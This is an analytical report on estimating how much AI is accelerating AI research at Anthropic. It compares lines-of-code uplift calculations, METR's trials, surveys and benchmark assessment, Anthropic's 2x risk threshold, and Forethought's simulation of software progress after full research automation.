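Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they change it. The engineer in METR's example uses the two spare hours to write four more pull requests, and ends the day with four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI, that output would have taken 12 hours instead of 8, so the speedup is 1.5x.

METR calls the 1.33x "uplift on old tasks" and the 1.5x "uplift on new tasks". The gain in value lies between them if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics behind this ranking. The old-task figure is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster, and the new-task figure is too high because it counts work that nobody would have done without AI. For the second reason, Epoch AI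 treats its own estimates of how long engineers would need to reproduce AI-assisted code by hand as an upper bound on the time saved.

The gap widens as AI improves. If coding is 8 times faster and takes half of a researcher's time both before and after AI, uplift is 1.78x on old tasks and 4.5x on new tasks, with Kwa's 2.83x in between. All three numbers describe the same researcher with the same tools, so a forecaster who uses an "uplift" from a survey needs to know which one the respondents had in mind.

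A related mistake is to measure the share of time spent on AI-assisted tasks after people adopt the tools. Kwa's formula requires the share from before adoption. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, asks how the answer changes if an analyst uses the later share instead. If faster coding has changed the share of time Anthropic's researchers spend coding, a time-use survey today would give the wrong exponent.

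### Cobb-Douglas and the elasticity of substitution

To get from 8x to 2.83x, Kwa uses a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one, Cobb-Douglas, is here

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

Each exponent is the share of time that the activity took before AI. A 1% increase in code raises output by about half a percent, regardless of how much code there already is. Researchers who divide their time to maximize research output will keep spending half of it on coding, however fast coding becomes. The amount of other work they do therefore stays constant, so multiplying code by 8 multiplies research output by √8.

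The formula includes an assumption about how well extra code makes up for a shortage of everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a second left shoe is useless without a second right one. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is exactly 1, and the constant-elasticity (CES) production function allows other values:

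research output = [0.5 × code^ρ + 0.5 × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on the elasticity between coding and the rest of AI research, as the table shows. Nobody knows this elasticity, and in many economic models a wrong value would make the answer badly wrong. Each row shows how much faster coding must have become to produce 8 times as much code, given a different elasticity.

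| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Two effects offset each other. If the elasticity is low, extra code adds little, so sensible researchers move their time to other work. They could then produce 8 times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, and they spend the time this saves on the work that was holding them back. If the elasticity is high, extra code is worth more, but researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour explains the same output.

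For a code multiplier M and a coding share β, a small rise in σ from 1 changes the logarithm of uplift at a rate of about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M].

The bracket is zero when M = e², or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is 0.08, and when β = 0.5 the whole expression is only 0.02.

This robustness depends on the increase in code output happening to be about 8x. If code output reached 30 times its old level, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from about 3.5x to 8.5x. Anthropic's figure for code output rose from 2.5x at the end of 2025 to 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026, so the same method may soon give a much less certain answer.

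The calculation also assumes that researchers allocate their time well. With an elasticity of zero, code output could not have more than doubled, because researchers would have had no use for the rest. Kwa therefore rules out very low elasticities. A sceptic could argue instead that the rest of research may really be a tight bottleneck, and that Anthropic's staff may be writing a lot of code that adds little. We can't tell which is right from the line count alone. Data on how researchers now spend their time would help, since they would spend 17% of it coding if the elasticity were 0.5 and 83% if it were 2.

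### From researchers to research

Greenblatt explains his labour exponent of 0.55 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He assumes that if researchers worked X times faster and had X times as much computing power for experiments, algorithmic progress would go X times faster, so his exponents for labour and computing power, 0.55 and 0.45, add up to one. The split is a judgement, and he considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. He notes that the choice makes a big difference.

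Anthropic's figures imply a much lower exponent. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said technical staff reported an average productivity uplift of about 4x. It estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than 2x, and that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40x. If 40x uplift gives 2x progress, the exponent is ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. Kwa's 2.83x uplift would then speed up progress by about 1.2x.

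Greenblatt is very sceptical of that claim and thinks an uplift of around 5x would be enough to double overall AI progress. Part of the difference may come from what the staff meant by productivity. Anthropic has not published the method behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the exponent and how much from the survey.

Kwa's 1.77x applies to research progress with computing power held constant. Converting it to a speedup of AI progress as a whole takes another step, because AI also improves when companies use more computing power to train it. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the first part, total progress goes 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.51 times as fast. On these assumptions, 1.77x would overstate the overall speedup even if every number in Kwa's chain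 were right.

### Putting ranges on the chain

Kwa gives ranges for some inputs but does not use them to calculate a distribution for research speedup. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this report's own.

In METR's early-2025 trial, AI multiplied the lines of code used for the same job by about 1.83 (1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 to adjust for this verbosity leaves 4.4 times as much human-equivalent code. This lowers the researcher uplift to 2.09x and the research speedup to 1.50x. The table varies one input at a time around this new central case.

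| Input | Range | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity factor | 1.22 to 2.57 | 1.68x to 1.37x |
| Share of time spent coding before AI | 35% to 65% | 1.33x to 1.69x |
| Exponent on researcher uplift | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.25x to 1.68x |

The verbosity row is narrow because Kwa's formulas shrink errors in the line count. Raising a number to the power 0.5 and then 0.55 is the same as raising it to the power 0.275, so halving the amount of code lowers the research speedup by only 17%. The formulas don't shrink errors in the exponents this way. The coding share and the exponent on uplift matter more than the line count, and both are informed guesses.

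If the three inputs are independent, and we treat the last two ranges roughly as 90% ranges, the inputs contribute about 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09 to the log standard deviation of the result. Squaring these contributions, adding them and taking the square root gives a total of about 0.13, and the 90% interval for the research speedup runs from about 1.2x to 1.9x. Only a few per cent of draws exceed 2x.

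Besides the age of the tools, the verbosity range has problems that the interval doesn't show. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the trial, also reports a different measure, on which developers using AI produced 47% more code for each hour they had expected the task to take without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Using 1.47 in place of 1.83 would raise the central research speedup to about 1.59x. Some of the extra code may also have been useful, since several developers admitted to doing more on a task when AI made it easy.

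Kwa also argues that verbosity can't explain most of the increase. In late 2025, when output per person reached 2.5 times its old level, AI was already writing most of the code, and he thinks later models were not much wordier. Even if the entire first 2.5x had been padding, output has since grown by another factor of 3.2, which would give a research speedup of about 1.4x. Kwa acknowledges that code may become more bloated as researchers stop reading it, which would weaken this argument.

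### What the chain leaves out

The largest omission is code that works but barely matters. At METR, people have used AI to build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo an entire statistical method for one sanity check. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic reports that its staff also build exploratory tools and do long-postponed clean-up that would not otherwise have happened. Some of this work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. But the engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on it.

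Kwa tries to account for this with a second model, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. If researchers previously spent between 30% and 90% of their coding time on low-stakes code, uplift falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers it to between 1.84x and 2.08x, which corresponds to a research speedup of 1.4x to 1.5x.

The chain also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding, such as reading, writing and analysing results, but this omission lowers the estimate. If AI makes this other work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's uplift rises from 2.83x to 3.22x, and the research speedup from 1.77x to 1.90x.

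Another assumption is that researchers use their time rationally. Directing AI agents can be more fun than the rest of the job, so people may do too much of it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to produce too many, but other things also influence how people spend their time. Unlike verbosity, this problem probably grows as the tools improve, so a fixed correction would not account for it.

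The 8x figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous year, so a few very prolific contributors could account for much of the rise. The average also includes people who work on products, and if the gains were concentrated outside research, the research speedup would be smaller.

Nate Rush, one of the lead researchers on METR's trial, combined several of these doubts in a comment on a draft of Kwa's note. He agrees that a 2x uplift for a single researcher is plausible, but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one number. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x than 8x. Kwa's formulas then give an uplift of 1.6x and a research speedup of 1.3x. Rush also objects more broadly that in the early days of AI improving itself, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going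 on fully".

The objection applies to the interval as well as to the central estimate. Rush's 1.3x falls within the 1.2x to 1.9x range, but that is partly luck, because the range doesn't account for worthless code. Combining his factor of two with the central verbosity correction of 1.83 lowers the middle of the distribution from 1.50x to 1.24x, near the bottom of the original interval.

### Trials and surveys

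If no single metric is enough, researchers can also run experiments or ask the people doing the work. METR has done both, and its results show that the two methods can produce very different estimates.

In Becker and colleagues' early-2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine-learning researchers had forecast even larger cuts than the developers, averaging 39% and 38% respectively.

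The developers forecast how long individual tasks would take fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after many hours of using it.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. The developers averaged five years' experience with their projects, which had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time cleaning up the ones they kept. Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to less familiar code or better AI systems, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

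METR began a second trial in August 2025 to measure newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because the developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, and people running several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

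The raw results were an 18% cut in time for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and a 4% cut for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the data were the ones AI helped most. The intervals cover sampling error but not this selection effect, so a forecaster who entered them unadjusted in a Monte Carlo model would be assuming that a known bias is zero.

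Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's judgement of what would have happened without AI. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, found a median speed gain of 3x and a median value gain of 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. Respondents put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and expected 2.5x by March 2027. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

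METR suspects that respondents to such surveys think of the tasks they do now, not the ones they would have done otherwise. Under Kwa's assumptions, the uplift on new tasks would be 4.5x, so staff could honestly answer 4x even if the value of their work had grown much less. Anthropic did ask about projects that people would have worked on regardless, but it says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

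METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported gains of 10x or more on at least two measures of value. It could examine the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the view that they corrected for the bias rather than overcorrected.

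A larger survey would not solve this. Suppose each person's answer contains a random error with a log standard deviation of 0.6, and everyone also overstates the gain by a factor of 1.5. At the 95% level, the random errors leave the average uncertain by about 34% in either direction with 16 respondents, and by about 6% with 349. In both cases the average is centred on a number 50% too high, because a bias that everyone shares does not average out.

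Developers in the first trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They believed they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were really working 0.84 times as fast. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by 1.5 would give an uplift of 2.7x and a research speedup of 1.7x, down from 2.1x. But there is no good reason to expect the same bias in different people using much better tools, and it could be larger or smaller.

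Shared bias distorts the total even more when several factors come from self-reports. A model that multiplied three such speedups, each overstated by 1.5x, would overstate the total by a factor of about 3.4. Anthropic used benchmark scores in its April 2026 system card to track how fast its models were improving. These scores don't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, so they offer a check that another survey cannot.

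## Measuring Anthropic's speedup from benchmark scores

The most detailed attempt to measure Anthropic's speedup from benchmark scores is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI.

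Kwa started with one cause, the growth in code, and multiplied it by a series of factors to estimate its effect on research. METR measured the total effect first and then asked how much of it AI had caused. This approach avoids several uncertain factors, but AI's share of the total is also uncertain.

### What METR was allowed to see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to the summary quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, their data included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal productivity surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

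Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

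METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even the unredacted version might not settle the matter, since researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together. METR had thought any large acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends on computing power and tends to get harder. Its conclusion is therefore less likely to be the result of confirmation bias.

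### From test scores to a rate of progress

The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate model ability and benchmark difficulty together.

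Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that Epoch built from mathematics problems:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of 0 gets the question right half the time. An ability of 1 raises that to 73%, and an ability of 2 to 88%. Both one-unit increases in ability count as equal progress on the index.

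To look for an acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The speedup is the later slope divided by the earlier one. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives the example of an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, a speedup of 2x.

With the break at October 2025, METR's estimate was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. A log-normal distribution with those limits would have a median of √(1.5 × 2.8) = 2.05, so METR's interval extends further above its estimate than a log-normal one would. A forecaster who typed "1.5 to 2.8" into Squiggle would raise the central estimate by about 8%. Squiggle would also treat the 95% interval as a 90% one.

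The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi writes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that scores had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed.

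### What the 95% interval leaves out

The interval describes the uncertainty in the ratio of the two slopes, given the index and the fitting method. Changing the method can change the estimate by more than the interval implies.

Anthropic's figures from April 2026 are an extreme example of how a speedup estimate can depend on the break date. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speedup of 1.86x. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a speedup of 4.3x, but only two months of releases were left to fit the second line. METR had a year of data after its break, so the exact date should matter less, but Thomas notes that METR's estimate still varied more across choices of method than within the interval.

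The baseline is also uncertain. METR considered reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than measured, the 1.9x estimate falls to about 1.6x.

The estimate also assumes that ten points at the top of the index represent as much improvement as ten points lower down, which may not be true. If each point in the newer range represented only three quarters as much improvement, the speedup would be 1.4x. The confidence interval does not account for this possibility.

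METR's staff gave a wider range for their overall judgement, which draws on all the evidence they saw, including the redacted parts. They thought the pace had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. METR attributes this conclusion to most, but not all, of the project's staff, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. The staff were less sure how far the conclusion extends to broader, less well-specified tasks.

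METR attached no probability to the range from 1.3x to 3x, but thezvi labels it a "CI". Anyone who puts the range into a model has to assume a probability, and the choice affects the result. Assuming a log-normal distribution, the 95% interval is 1.2x to 3.3x if the original range covers 90%, and 1.04x to 3.7x if it covers 80%. The wider interval nearly includes 1x, which would mean no acceleration.

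### Trying other curves

Two straight lines are only one way to describe an acceleration. In April 2026, before Anthropic had trained most of the unreleased models in METR's data, Epoch AI tested eight shapes on four measures of AI capability. The shapes ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether the top-ranked curve changed when it dropped a single observation or, in some versions, a tenth of the data. This tests how well a curve forecasts, which is harder than fitting scores already seen.

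Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete half the time) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the scores best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose about two to three times as fast as the other.

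Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. This limits a forecaster who needs a number much more than one who only wants to know whether progress has sped up. The two-line fit implies a new pace that stays constant after the break. If Anthropic's pace had instead climbed steadily from its old level after October 2025, an average of 1.9x over the year would mean a pace of 2.8x by the end of it. METR says it might have underestimated the acceleration, in part because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

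The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models on similar problems by rewarding correct answers. METR is concerned that Anthropic's index, which also focuses on tasks with checkable answers, may overstate improvement on other tasks.

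### Random and systematic errors

Time horizons show why some errors matter more than others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar ones. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it, which METR either observes or estimates.

If the human times for each family are wrong by a random factor of about two in either direction, the average across 80 families is off by only about 8%. But an error shared by all the families doesn't average out, just as in the productivity surveys. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too. Running the models more times would not reduce either error, because both come from the human times.

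A constant systematic error distorts an estimate of acceleration less than an error that changes over time does. If every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, the old and new models are wrong by the same factor, and the growth rate is unaffected. But if a fifth of the measured pace since October 2025 came from models improving at benchmarks without improving at real work, METR's 1.9x would really be 1.5x.

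Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening in this way. He cites data from inside OpenAI showing that the length of real tasks its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his argument is a reason to doubt the 1.9x figure but doesn't measure its error. METR also saw evidence of the opposite error, since growth in Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

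The formula can also introduce errors. METR calculates horizons by fitting a two-parameter curve to each model's successes and failures, and the top and bottom of this curve can't move separately (METR, 2026). If a model improves on long tasks, which it completes only a fifth of the time, its estimated 80% horizon can therefore fall even if it has got no worse at short tasks. METR has considered more flexible statistical models, including ones where a task's difficulty for AI differs from the time a person needs. It called their effect unclear but thought they were relatively unlikely to move results outside the existing intervals.

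### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Even a perfect measurement of the acceleration would not show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It thinks that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's public index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. New training methods may therefore be able to nearly double the pace of progress even without much help from AI in the research, which is a reason for caution when inferring Anthropic's speedup from benchmark scores.

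METR's interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace, though they are hard to interpret. In informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't carry over directly to the whole company. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a 12-fold productivity gain would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling on the benchmarks.

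In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's doubling with its 80% guess to get an AI-caused speedup of 1.7x, which they used to revise their forecasts. But "80% of a doubling" can mean at least three things.

The simplest reading adds AI's share of the increase to the old pace. The pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI caused 0.8 of the increase, so its speedup is 1.8x. A second reading splits the logarithm of the doubling 80/20, which gives 2^0.8 = 1.74x for AI and 2^0.2 = 1.15x for everything else. The third compares today's pace with the pace without AI's contribution. Other causes would still have raised the pace to 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2 = 1.67x. This reading is the closest to the definition in *Takeoff Forecast*, which compares a company's progress with and without AI.

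The table applies each rule to the central estimates and to the ends of the staff's range.

| Total acceleration | Additive share | Share of the logarithm | Pace with AI ÷ pace without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.23x | 1.23x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.67x | 1.61x |
| 2x | 1.80x | 1.74x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 2.60x | 2.41x | 2.14x |

A rounded figure of 1.7x could come from applying either of the last two rules to 2x, or the additive rule to 1.9x. The choice of rule hardly matters near the bottom of the range, but at 3x it changes the result by about a fifth.

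The additive figure also overstates the total in a model that multiplies factors. If AI contributed 1.8x and other causes 1.2x, the product is 2.16x, more than the doubling they are supposed to explain. The other two rules give pairs of factors that multiply to exactly 2x.

METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the logarithm is a guess. Suppose the share is equally likely to be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and the staff's range of 1.3x to 3x is a 90% log-normal interval. If the two are independent, the AI-caused speedup has a median of about 1.7x and a 90% interval of 1.2x to 2.5x. Fixing the share at 80% narrows the interval only slightly, to 1.2x to 2.4x, so most of the uncertainty comes from the size of the acceleration.

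Independence is doubtful, though. A fixed share of 80% implies that when the total is larger, the causes other than AI were stronger too. If those causes contributed 1.15x whatever the total, all the remaining uncertainty would be about AI's contribution, and the staff's range would become 1.13x to 2.6x.

### Just below two

A small difference near 2x matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses 2x as a threshold. The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes it as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

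METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

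Both descriptions of 1.97 are correct, but they give very different impressions of how likely it was that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of two. If the indicator was the best central estimate, and was as uncertain as the staff's later range of 1.3x to 3x (read as a 90% range), there was about a 48% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower this chance, but even a central estimate of 1.8x would leave it at about one in three. A reader who saw only "not yet" would probably have guessed a much lower chance.

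In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Whether the estimate crosses the threshold also depends on how the threshold is defined. Its baseline is progress before AI assistance, while METR's assessment starts in March 2024, when researchers were already using AI to some extent. If AI had made progress 10% faster during METR's baseline period, an acceleration of 1.9x would be 2.1x relative to the earlier pace, which is above the threshold. But if only the acceleration caused by AI counts, METR's central figures give about 1.7x, which is below it.

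### Comparison with lines of code

Kwa's estimate of 1.77x from lines of code is close to the AI-caused 1.74x mostly by coincidence. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026 and estimated the speedup of research with computing power held constant. METR estimated how fast the models themselves were improving in October, including gains from larger training runs.

The estimates are easier to compare under Greenblatt's assumption that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. Kwa's 1.77x then becomes a 1.5x speedup of overall progress, and the version corrected for verbosity becomes 1.3x, both below 1.74x. Some of the gap may be real growth between spring and October, since The Indian Express reports that the 12x in Anthropic's polls was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. The estimates are also not fully independent, because METR too had Anthropic's data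 on lines of code.

Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7x is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On Greenblatt's assumptions, an overall speedup of 1.74x requires research to go 2.1 times as fast and researchers to work about 3.9 times as fast. Anthropic's April claim that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40x implies that the same speedup would require researchers to work about 19 times as fast. The staff's own estimate of 12x falls between the two, so the benchmark result can't settle the disagreement over how much researchers' productivity matters.

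## Forethought's simulation of AI research after full automation

The speedups in the two previous sections come from AI that helps human researchers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated how fast and how far AI might progress after it takes over the research completely. Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, and Daniel Eth had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that full automation might cause such an explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software while computing hardware stays fixed.

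The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power stays constant from then on. Each draw consists of one value for each of four inputs.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
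| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |
| Gain from extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |

The first three parameters matter most. The fourth, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computers.

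### Where the ranges came from

Davidson and Houlden compared several methods of estimating the initial speedup. Five AI researchers' direct estimates imply 10x for software progress, while their estimates for separate sources of speedup imply 28x. Interviews about how much a shortage of computing power would slow people down led to 21x. *Takeoff Forecast* estimated 5x for a somewhat weaker AI system and 417x for a stronger one.

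The remaining method multiplies two factors. Having 30 times as many researchers gives 30^0.3 = 2.8x, and having each think 30 times as fast gives 30^0.5 = 5.5x, for a total of 15x. Both exponents depend on the same guess of 0.5 for the importance of labour relative to computing power, so an error in that guess shifts both factors in the same direction. Replacing 0.5 with Greenblatt's alternatives of 0.3 and 0.7 changes the total to 5x and 45x.

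Most of these figures are well above the median of 8x. Davidson and Houlden chose a low value because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

The median for r comes from a series of adjustments to one measurement by Epoch AI, which found that the efficiency of training computer-vision models doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers.

| Adjustment | Effect | Resulting r |
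|---|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No larger hardware to find new algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden then allowed for an error of a factor of three in either direction. Independent errors of a factor of 1.6 in each of the five multiplied numbers would give a range about that wide. A factor of 1.6 seems optimistic for the post-training adjustment, which is based on little data.

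The most speculative input is how far AI is from the limits of efficient learning. Training the first fully automated researcher might take 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for a lifetime of human learning. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimated that AI learns 100 to 1,000,000 times less efficiently than humans. They also listed seven ways to improve on human learning, such as better data (3x to 300x) and freedom from the brain's physical constraints (3x to 100x).

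Multiplying the seven low ends gives about four factors of ten, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Forethought cut the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, then added the eighth range, for the gap to human learning, to get 6 to 16. As in the laboratory example, multiplying end points treats all the factors as extreme together. If all eight ranges were independent 90% ranges, the total would run from about 10 to 16 factors of ten, before any allowance for overlap.

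### One path by hand

Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software had been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI. They also assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. They treat each factor of ten as one year of overall progress. The median distance to the limits is therefore 11 years of overall progress, or 88 doublings.

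With the median initial speedup of 8x, the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or 11.4 days. The length of each later doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the exponent is −0.05, so the second doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the first. If r were 1, the exponent would be zero and the pace would stay at 8x. If r were below 1, the exponent would be positive and each doubling would take longer than the last.

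The simulation accounts for the limits by reducing r by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Here r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, each time. Repeating the two steps gives this path.

| Months after full automation | Doublings so far | r | Length of a doubling | Software progress relative to recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 8x |
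| 4.7 | 15 | 1.00 | 9 days | 10.7x |
| 9 | 29 | 0.80 | 12 days | 7.8x |
| 12 | 35.5 | 0.72 | 17 days | 5.4x |
| 24 | 47 | 0.56 | 58 days | 1.6x |

On the median path, the first year contains 35.5 doublings, or about 4.4 years of overall AI progress. A constant 8x speedup would have produced 4.0 years, so the feedback loop adds only about a tenth, and nearly all the rest comes from the initial speedup. The second year brings another 1.4 years of progress.

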